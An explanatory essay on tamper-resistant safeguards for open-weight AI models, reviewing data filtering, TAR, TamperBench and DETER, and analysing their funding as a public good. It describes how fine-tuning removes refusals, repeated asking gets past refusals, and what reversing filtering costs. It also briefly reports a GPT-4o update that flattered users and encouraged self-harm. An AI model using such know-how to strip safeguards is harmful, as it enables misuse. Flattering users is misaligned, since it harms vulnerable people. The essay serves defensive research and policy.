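# Paying for tamper-resistant safeguards in released AI models as a shared public good

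## Released models and safeguards that survive modification

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and change. Companies that release these models usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, often cheaply. Researchers in a small field are looking for protections that are harder to remove, known as tamper-resistant safeguards. Their results are useful to every developer that releases a model, so no single developer has much reason to pay for all of the research.

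### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program turns text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in October 2026, has about 3 trillion weights (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026).

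Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the program predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each round of adjustments is called a step. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure on the pretrained model with much less data. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and a hospital or law firm might use it to adapt a general model to its own documents.

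In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, and their heaviest fine-tuning attack used 300 million, less than a thousandth as much. Yet a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Jain and colleagues (2023) suggested that this is because fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that the model already has. A capability can therefore seem to be gone until a little more fine-tuning brings it back.

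### What a developer gives up by releasing a model

A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can put safeguards between the model and its users. One filter checks each request before it reaches the model, another checks the answer before it reaches the user, and staff review the logs for misuse and close the accounts of people who keep asking about, say, enhancing a pathogen. These safeguards are not part of the model, and they work because users can reach it only through the company's servers.

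Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them on a private machine with software of their own choosing, and can easily leave out the developer's filter. The developer can't read logs of what they do or close their account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still think publishing filters alongside a model can be very valuable, presumably because many of the people who build on the model want them.

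The developer also cannot take a release back. Casper and colleagues compare two episodes at OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It gave up that option with gpt-oss-120b when it released the model's weights. People were soon downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and OpenAI has no reliable way to reach the copies.

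Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity in a way that weakens its safeguards. Researchers have studied fine-tuning most, but other forms include deleting some of the weights, merging the model with another, and interfering with the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. Tampering can also be unintentional. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour, so a firm that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may weaken its safeguards without noticing.

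Many people remove safeguards on purpose. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) counted some 7,000 results on Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", the community's labels for models without safeguards. Many users of these models may only want a less restrictive chatbot. But Casper also cited findings by the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks child abuse images online, that offenders favour open models for producing such images because they can work offline, where no moderator can see them.

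Open weights also have real benefits, which the people who warn about them tend to acknowledge readily. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, mentions that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or withdraw. Some safety research is also impossible without the weights. The main reason to try to build a safeguard that survives release is that it would let people keep these benefits at a lower risk.

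### Refusal and ignorance

Without outside protections, the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, and how the developer built them matters a good deal.

The usual method is refusal training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe. This teaches the model to decline but doesn't remove the chemistry it learned in pretraining. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible for anyone with the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, and testers got past the refusals without modifying the weights, by asking a few more times.

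Developers can instead remove hazardous text from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns the material. This is called pretraining data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used it for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The stricter version of their filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn up. The milder version ran some of those documents through a small classifier model and restored the ones it classified as harmless. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which ought to take much more data and training than overwriting a trained behavior.

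Developers can also try to erase particular knowledge from a finished model through further training, a method called unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and that in tests by outsiders the erased knowledge has tended to come back quickly.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data also has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. Offensive hacking and defensive security also draw on much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can remove the offensive skills and keep the defensive ones.

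### What makes a safeguard tamper-resistant

A tamper-resistant safeguard is a protection built into a model's weights that is hard to remove without ruining the model. Anyone can destroy a safeguard by scrambling the weights, but that also ruins the model, and an attacker wants one that still works.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures tamper resistance in training updates. An attacker fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of harmful examples, and the model's resistance to that attack is the number of updates it takes for the average error on those examples to fall to a set threshold. Its resistance to a family of attacks is the number of updates the fastest attack in the family needs. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how many minutes the door holds against someone with a given set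 of tools. A figure for tamper resistance therefore applies only to a particular list of attacks, and it can fall if someone finds a faster attack that wasn't on the list.

Casper and colleagues write that people can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the practical aim is to make this onerous. Their claim is hard to dispute, because the attacker has all the model's weights and could, as a last resort, resume pretraining to restore the missing material. Having no information about a capability does not by itself make a model resistant, since Rosati and colleagues constructed such a model that recovers the capability in a single update.

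Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether the need to find suitable training data would delay an attacker for long. A safeguard might well stop a lone amateur but not a state laboratory. The value of such a safeguard depends on who is likely to misuse the released models and how capable those models have become.

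### Who releases capable models, and how far they trail

Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Moonshot has since followed Kimi K3 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 4 November 2026. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December.

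*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while Ergo's lag was 177 days. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released. The figures also exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not yet released to the public, so the lag behind the best existing models may be longer.

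Other measures give somewhat longer lags. On an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is longer for hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index in October, scored 160. That puts it six to seven months behind, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months using its own hacking exercises.

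It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Hedlin writes that it is, and AISI's figures suggest the same for hacking, where the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But in the list of estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average general lag grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, which analysed 17 benchmarks some time after January 2025, found that open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten on those with secret questions. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

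Even so, a lag of months is short. AISI treats it as time for defenders who can use the best closed models to prepare for when similar abilities are available without the same protections. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. By October, GLM-5.3 was within a few points of both on Epoch's index.

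Chinese companies lead in released models, and data filtering has to happen before pretraining, so outsiders can't add it to a finished model. Moonshot or Z.ai would have to decide to do it. If American firms or the British government pay for better methods, those methods will reduce the danger from the most capable released models only if Chinese developers can get them and want to use them. Hedlin wants the United States to share them, much as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

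### Research that rivals pay for together

Sharing a method is easy. O'Brien and colleagues put their code, data and models online, and they estimate that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. But a firm that pays to develop a method earns little from it if every rival can use it for free, which is the usual problem with public goods. Casper ended the talk on open-weight models by saying that managing their risks would take a collective effort, but did not discuss who would fund it.

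Other industries have set up research consortia for problems of this kind, in which several organisations jointly fund and direct research. SEMATECH brought together fourteen American chipmakers in 1987 to improve their manufacturing when Japanese competitors were pulling ahead, with the federal government paying about half the cost. The Structural Genomics Consortium, funded by drug companies, governments and charities since the early 2000s, works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that matter for medicine and publishes them without taking patents. Both persuaded competitors to fund research they would then have to share. Nobody has yet settled who should pay for research on safeguards that survive release, or on what terms.

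## What research on tamper resistance has delivered

Of the approaches to tamper resistance that researchers have tried, filtering the training data clearly works best. Even so, an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the best-known example of such filtering with less than $100 of computing time. Anyone considering funding more of this research would want to know why the other methods did worse, and whether a better safeguard would still be worth having in a few years.

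### Training against simulated attacks

Much of the early work tried to strengthen models after pretraining, and the results were fragile. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods of this kind. The most ambitious attempt to do better was Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024).

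TAR simulates the attack during training. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its answers about weapons. This safeguard can be easy to remove. The training program then runs two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, the program copies the model and attacks the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps on hazardous text, much as a real attacker would. In the outer loop, it measures how much hazardous ability the copy has regained and adjusts the original's weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. It also trains the original on ordinary text to keep it useful, then repeats the process on the improved version. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the outer loop 750 times when suppressing hazardous knowledge, and they drew the simulated attacks from a varied set so that the model wouldn't learn to resist only one.

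In symbols, the program looks for the weights θ that minimise

4 × T(attack(θ)) + R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. T, which is averaged over the attacks, is small when the attacked model is still bad at the hazardous subject. R is small when the unattacked model is still good at everything else. The 4 sets how much the first aim counts relative to the second. Working out exactly how a change in θ would affect the weights after 64 steps of fine-tuning would take far too much computing, so the program instead finds the adjustment that would make the attacked copy worse at the hazardous subject and applies it directly to the original.

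The choice of T matters a good deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues made the obvious choice and rewarded large errors on hazardous text, the attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell, so the model had learned only to delay the attack briefly. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, which means the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over the possible next tokens. This eventually held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

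Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, using 28 different attacks. Most of these ran for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing gives 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. After the attacks, models protected by one of four other safeguards recovered to between 57% and 60% on average, while the TAR model reached only 31%. Results for chemistry and hacking were similar. Two of the 28 attacks succeeded against TAR, a weakness the team expected later work to fix easily.

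TAR's protection lowered the model's score on general knowledge, excluding biology, from 67% to 55%. TAR was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 73% against the same model with ordinary refusal training.

### TamperBench

For some time it was hard to tell how well TAR and its rivals worked, because each team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had tried to make more resistant to tampering, including the TAR version.

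Hossain and colleagues tested each model against nine kinds of tampering, two of them harmless in intent. For each model and kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most damaging one, because a badly configured attack can make a weak safeguard look strong. The researchers also threw out any attack that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

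Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added protection scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-weight model and a 70-billion-weight model were about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-weight counterparts.

TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, one of the better results. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues attribute 0.08 of that loss to the model not answering in the requested format. The rest came from wrong answers. Few developers would release a model whose score had dropped this much.

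Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven safeguards and applied each to three models. Four of the seven changed the average harmfulness score by at most 0.04 on the two instruction-tuned models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. The safeguards did better against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. With well-chosen settings, Booster cut the score on one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. So some of these methods might protect a firm that fine-tunes on a dataset with a few harmful examples, even if they do little against someone trying to break them.

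TamperBench measures whether a model will help with harmful requests, which was TAR's weakest area in its designers' own tests. We therefore can't infer much from TAR's poor result about how well it suppresses knowledge. More importantly, Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests, and did not test filtering.

### Filtering the training data

The main evidence for filtering pretraining data comes from *Deep Ignorance*. These datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, and having a capable model read them all would be expensive, so the filter O'Brien and colleagues built starts with a cheap step.

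O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on worrying areas of biology. A simple text search checks every document in the training data for these terms. Documents with too few of them, about 92% of the pretraining data, pass without further checks. The rest can go to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples to tell hazardous biology from harmless text such as an ordinary article about infections. Because the classifier reads so few documents, filtering takes less than 1% of the computing used for training.

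O'Brien and colleagues then pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests, and no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of hazardous knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, says this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training.

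The contrast was even clearer when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text with nothing hazardous in it. The filtered models still lacked hazardous knowledge, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that retrains a finished model to garble its own processing of hazardous text, rapidly stopped working. One would expect this if, as Jain and colleagues suggested, fine-tuning mostly hides what a model has learned, because filtering leaves much less to uncover.

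Filtering whole documents is rather crude, though. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages, and hazardous facts could get in the same way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of the page. Their models were too small to be dangerous, so they tried to keep medical knowledge out of them while leaving biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

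Rathi and Radford also found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. This is evidence against a common worry about filtering, that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it.

The latest idea is to use the removed documents in training. O'Brien and colleagues had already tried something similar, by training on false biology that another model had written for the purpose, but this added little to filtering and often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) took a simpler approach in *DETER*. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on filtered text, they trained for one step on the removed medical documents with the direction of the adjustment reversed, so that the model got worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning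 each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (weights) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and DETER | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The trend is encouraging, and the models lost little of their general ability. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the amounts are small, and that they haven't shown the trend continues in larger models or holds for actually dangerous subjects.

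### Whether filtering gets stronger as models grow

The largest filtered model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many. Someone paying for this research would therefore be betting on how the results change with size, and there is little evidence about that.

In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing filtering alone took slightly fewer training tokens as the models grew. Each token takes more compute to train on in a larger model, so the total compute needed would still have risen about sevenfold for a model nine times the size. They found a much steeper rise with DETER, where the number of tokens also increased.

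Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a more favourable pattern in models that predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and left proteins from viruses out of the training data. Larger models lost more of their ability with viral proteins, and restoring it took more tokens and more computing. However, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that full recovery would cost under $80 even for the largest model.

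They also estimated the cost of reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. A single attack of 10,000 steps would take about ten hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or roughly $50 at current rental prices. Even if the cost rose in proportion to model size, the same attack on a model with 700 billion weights would cost about $5,000. Filtering would have to improve considerably, or the cost of reversing it would have to rise much faster than model size, before computing costs alone would deter a determined attacker.

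### Where filtering falls short

Filtered models can still use hazardous text supplied with a question, and O'Brien and colleagues looked for a way to stop this. They used 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking kept the filtered models from using the summaries, so the two safeguards complement each other. But none of the combinations withstood attackers who both tampered with the model and supplied the text.

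How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could just read it. That seems fair for a question with a one-line answer, but it is less convincing for a long project, where a model might have to find, compare and apply dozens of papers. Human experts are better than novices at searching the literature in their own field. Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a model that lacks knowledge of the field would still be at a disadvantage even with a search engine.

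Filtering has also disappointed in one well-known case. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters for hazardous material that it had built for GPT-4o, and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, and it didn't. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. But the comparison mainly tests the halving, which still left plenty of biology to learn from, so it is weak evidence against removing hazardous material thoroughly. It does suggest that a developer can report having filtered its data without having made the model much safer.

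How well data filtering works also depends on the subject being filtered. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic text removed, and found that they were not consistently harder to tamper with than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Being abusive or willing to help with a crime takes no such knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost anywhere.

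Hacking does take precise knowledge, but that knowledge is harder to filter because it overlaps with defensive skills. None of the filtering experiments described here tried, as they all dealt with biology or medicine. This is a serious gap, given how quickly open-weight models have been improving at hacking. For now, money spent on filtering would mainly buy protection against biological misuse, and perhaps chemical misuse.

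### The moving target

The most general objection to this work is that no safeguard can last. Undoing one takes computing, which gets cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve. If the cost of a given attack falls by a factor of four each year, a safeguard must cost $640,000 to undo today in order to cost an attacker $10,000 three years from now. If only the chips improve, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, the safeguard must still cost about $27,000 to undo today. Undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* costs less than $100.

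The protection a safeguard can offer is also limited by the cost of training a new model, which is falling. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large fraction of what the model cost to pretrain, because at that point the attacker could train a model without safeguards. AI agents are also getting better at the engineering that tampering requires, which helps people who couldn't have done it themselves. And if another developer releases a more capable model without such protection, attackers can use that model instead of tampering with the protected one.

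All of this seems right, but it shows only that safeguards are temporary. A temporary safeguard can still be useful if somebody uses the time it provides. AISI already regards the months before open models catch up with closed ones as a chance for defenders to prepare, and a safeguard that held for another year or two would give them longer. Making safeguards slower and more expensive to remove also has some value, since it deters people with little money or patience. This deterrent is weaker for biological weapons, because a $10,000 computing bill will hardly stop a group that can pay for a laboratory.

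A better reply is that suitable text can be hard for an attacker to get. The estimate of less than $100 assumes that a suitable dataset is ready to download, and the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used one that other researchers had already assembled. Building that dataset and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert effort, even for fairly harmless text. Assembling dangerous text takes the kind of expertise that the attacker presumably wanted from the model. Cheaper chips don't lower this barrier, but its strength depends heavily on the subject. It offers little protection for the models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, because most of the relevant protein data is already public. No one knows how good the text has to be for an attack to work, and O'Brien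 and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Cheaper computing also makes no difference when nobody is trying to remove a safeguard. If a hospital fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records, the model will still lack the knowledge of pathogens that was filtered out. Preventing such accidents is less dramatic than stopping a terrorist, but there is better evidence that safeguards can do it.

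The objection is stronger against a particular safeguarded model than against the research behind it. The safeguards on a model released this year may be easy to remove in three years. But the developer can filter the training data for its next model in the same way, and so can every other developer, at little cost.

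## In what sense these safeguards are a public good

O'Brien and colleagues published a filter that any developer can copy for free, and copying it leaves the original as useful as before. Economists call something with these two properties a public good, and they have a standard explanation of why markets supply too little of it. That explanation fits research on safeguards quite well but fits the use of safeguards in actual models less well, so a fund could pay for excellent research without making released models any safer.

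### Samuelson's condition

A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. It is non-excludable if there is no practical way to keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the modern idea of non-rivalry to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954, and that of non-excludability to Richard Musgrave in 1959. National defence has both properties and a grain of rice has neither. A film in a cinema is a "club good" because it is non-rival but the cinema can turn away people without tickets.

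Hardly anything fits the definition of a public good perfectly. KEI's *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions, quotes a 1955 article in which Samuelson called the pure public good "a strong polar case" and expected many real cases to be blends. Whether a supplier can exclude people depends on law and technology. Anyone with a radio could once tune in to a broadcast, but digital broadcasters can lock out people who haven't paid.

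A shopper buys rice until another bag is worth less to her than its price. With a public good, everyone uses the same unit at once, so the value of one more unit is the total of what it is worth to each of them. Samuelson's condition is that society should keep adding units until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB₁ is what one more unit is worth to the first person, MB₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and MC is what that unit costs.

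Suppose there are five developers, and a research programme on safeguards costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of them. The joint benefit is $20 million, so the programme is worth funding. A follow-up programme at the same cost might be worth $2.5 million to each, or $12.5 million in total, and a third only $1.5 million to each, or $7.5 million in total. By Samuelson's condition, the developers should fund only the first two. But no developer would fund even the first alone, because it would spend $10 million for a benefit of $4 million.

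If the developers split the cost of the first programme, each would pay 2 and receive 4. But each would gain more if only the others paid. The table shows one developer's net gain, assuming that the programme goes ahead if anyone is willing to pay and that those who pay share the cost equally.

| Other developers who pay | Net gain from paying | Net gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
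| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

A developer does better by not paying in every row. If all five developers reason this way, nobody pays, and each gets 0 instead of 2.

An agreement that takes effect only if all five sign could solve this if the threat to cancel were credible, since each developer would then choose between 2 and 0. The threat isn't very credible, because a developer thinking of refusing knows that the other four can still gain 1.5 each by going ahead without it. Three developers can also fund the programme and come out slightly ahead, but two can't, so the arrangement fails if more than two free ride.

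People free ride less than this reasoning predicts. In a typical experiment, university students receive some money and choose how much to put in a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contributions usually come to between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall as the game goes on and rise if the players can talk face to face. A company that answers to shareholders may well be less generous than these students. Still, a handful of developers that deal with each other for years can talk, which might raise their contributions too.

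The example also counts only the benefits to developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and that companies may therefore spend too little on preventing them. If the research is worth another 30 to the public, its total benefit is 50, and a programme costing 25 is worth funding. The five developers would still turn it down, even if they cooperated perfectly, because their joint benefit is only 20. An industry body that ended free riding among its members could therefore still spend far too little.

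### Olson and the size of the group

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are worse than small ones at providing themselves with public goods. In a large group, each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, nobody notices whether a particular member has paid, and organising everyone costs more. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to justify paying the full cost. If the programme were worth 12 to one of the five developers, that developer would fund it alone and the other four would get it for nothing. Olson expected the members with the most at stake to pay more than their share.

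Later economists objected that the point about shares applies only when members divide up a fixed benefit, whereas each member gets the full benefit of a non-rival good. With fifty developers instead of five, the programme would still cost 10 and be worth 4 to each, so any three of them could still fund it at a profit. A large group is also more likely to include one member who would pay for everything. But the loss if nobody pays grows with the group, in this example from 10 to 190.

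For research on safeguards, the number of developers probably matters less than whether any one of them, or an outside body, cares enough to pay for it. Only a few companies release models close to the best open ones, so Olson's other arguments in favor of small groups are mildly encouraging. Group size matters more once the research is done and developers have to use it.

### The method, the tools and the protected model

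People who call tamper-resistant safeguards a public good could mean the method for building them, the tools for applying and testing that method, or the protection in a particular model. Only the method comes close to the textbook definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from particular steam engines, which are not. A published method for filtering data resembles the idea, since any number of developers can use it and nobody can take it back after publication. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls what safety research provides "essentially a public good", partly because nearly all the cost comes before anyone can use the results and much of the benefit goes to others.

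A developer can exclude rivals from what it learns about filtering data by not publishing it, and much useful knowledge does stay private. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents released with models often omit how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power this took, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeded in one model and fell short in another. Published evidence is thinnest for very large models, and what a company learns from filtering their data may benefit only that company.

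The tools include lists of hazardous terms, classifiers, sets of test questions and programs that run standard attacks. These are files, so copying them costs almost nothing, but a test loses its value if developers train on its questions or design safeguards to withstand only the attacks it contains. Tests are therefore partly rival, because one developer's use can spoil them for the others. The usual remedy is to keep some of the questions and attacks secret. Somebody then has to run the test, using staff and computers that can't serve two developers at once. Whoever runs it can also turn away developers who haven't paid, which makes a secret test closer to a club good.

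A classifier that filters out hazardous biology could also help an attacker collect it, which is a reason not to give the best classifiers to everybody. Filters also need upkeep. Casper and colleagues mention the many languages of internet text as one obstacle to filtering at scale, and a filter that works well only in English would be of limited use to Chinese developers. Maintaining a filter in a dozen languages would benefit everyone, but it is dull work, and a research fund might neglect it in favour of new methods.

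Each developer, however, has to protect its own models and pay for doing so. The cost can be small, as it was for the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering should take an even smaller share of the computing for larger models, since each document is filtered only once, whatever the model's size. But Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models will need more thorough filtering. They also warn that flaws in a filter's design may show up only at the end of a long training run, when the developer might have to start again.

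Other methods reduce a model's general performance more. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, using TAR to protect a model against relearning chemistry or hacking lowered its general knowledge score by 10 or 12 points, about as much as for biology. Even a cheap filter could be expensive for a company that sells to drug developers if it removes a lot of harmless biology along with the dangerous kind.

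Unlike a mill owner who buys a steam engine and gets the power it produces, a developer that protects its model pays the full cost while most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise have been victims of misuse. Protecting a model contributes to another public good, a lower risk of misuse, which depends on individual contributions in an unusual way.

### Discovery and adoption

In most textbook examples of public goods, everyone's contributions simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other possibilities. With a "best-shot" good, the community gets only the largest individual contribution, and with a "weakest-link" good it gets only the smallest:

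best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ is the first member's contribution, and X is the amount everyone gets. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the difference between best-shot and weakest-link goods with a city's defences. The defence is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest matters, and a weakest-link good if it has a single wall of uneven height and attackers go for the lowest point.

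Discovering a safeguard is roughly a best-shot good. Once one team finds and publishes a method that works, every developer has it, and the failed attempts add little. Hirshleifer found that this worsens the usual shortage of public goods, because nobody gains by paying for an attempt that someone else's will beat. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported this, as subjects free rode most on best-shot goods.

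In practice, nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed. If five teams each have an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and a sixth team would raise it to 88%. Later research also builds on earlier research, as DETER built on data filtering. Funding several attempts therefore makes sense, though each adds less than the one before.

Adoption is closer to a weakest-link good, because attackers can turn to whichever capable model is unprotected. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model of a kind another considers too dangerous to release. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly notes that one company's security gives people only limited protection if a competitor's systems are vulnerable.

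Hirshleifer found that shortages of weakest-link goods tend to be milder than shortages of ordinary public goods. A member who contributes less reduces the amount that everybody gets, including that member, so nobody can free ride on the others. Varian showed that if all the members have the same costs and benefits, the best outcome they can sustain without coordination is also the best one for the group. Harrison and Hirshleifer also found the least free riding with weakest-link goods.

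Adoption is still a problem even if a government pays the 10 for the research and the method is free to all. Applying it costs each of the five developers 1. Each gets the benefit of 4 only if all five apply it, since otherwise anyone planning misuse would pick an unprotected model.

If all five developers apply the method, each gains 3 and none would want to drop out, but a developer that applies it alone loses 1. Universal adoption and no adoption are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. Applying the method is worthwhile for a developer only if it sees more than a one in four chance that all four others will do the same. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to apply it, the developer must be at least 71% sure of each one. With twenty developers the figure would be 93%, so Olson's worry about large groups applies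 again.

Now suppose that applying the method would cost one of the five developers 5, because many of its customers are biologists. It would lose 1 even if everyone else took part, so it declines. The other four expect this, so they decline too. The government has spent 10 on a method that works, but no model is safer. This matches Varian's general finding that in the weakest-link case, the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. If members' costs differ, adding more members makes things worse, because a group of twenty is likely to include a more reluctant member than a group of five.

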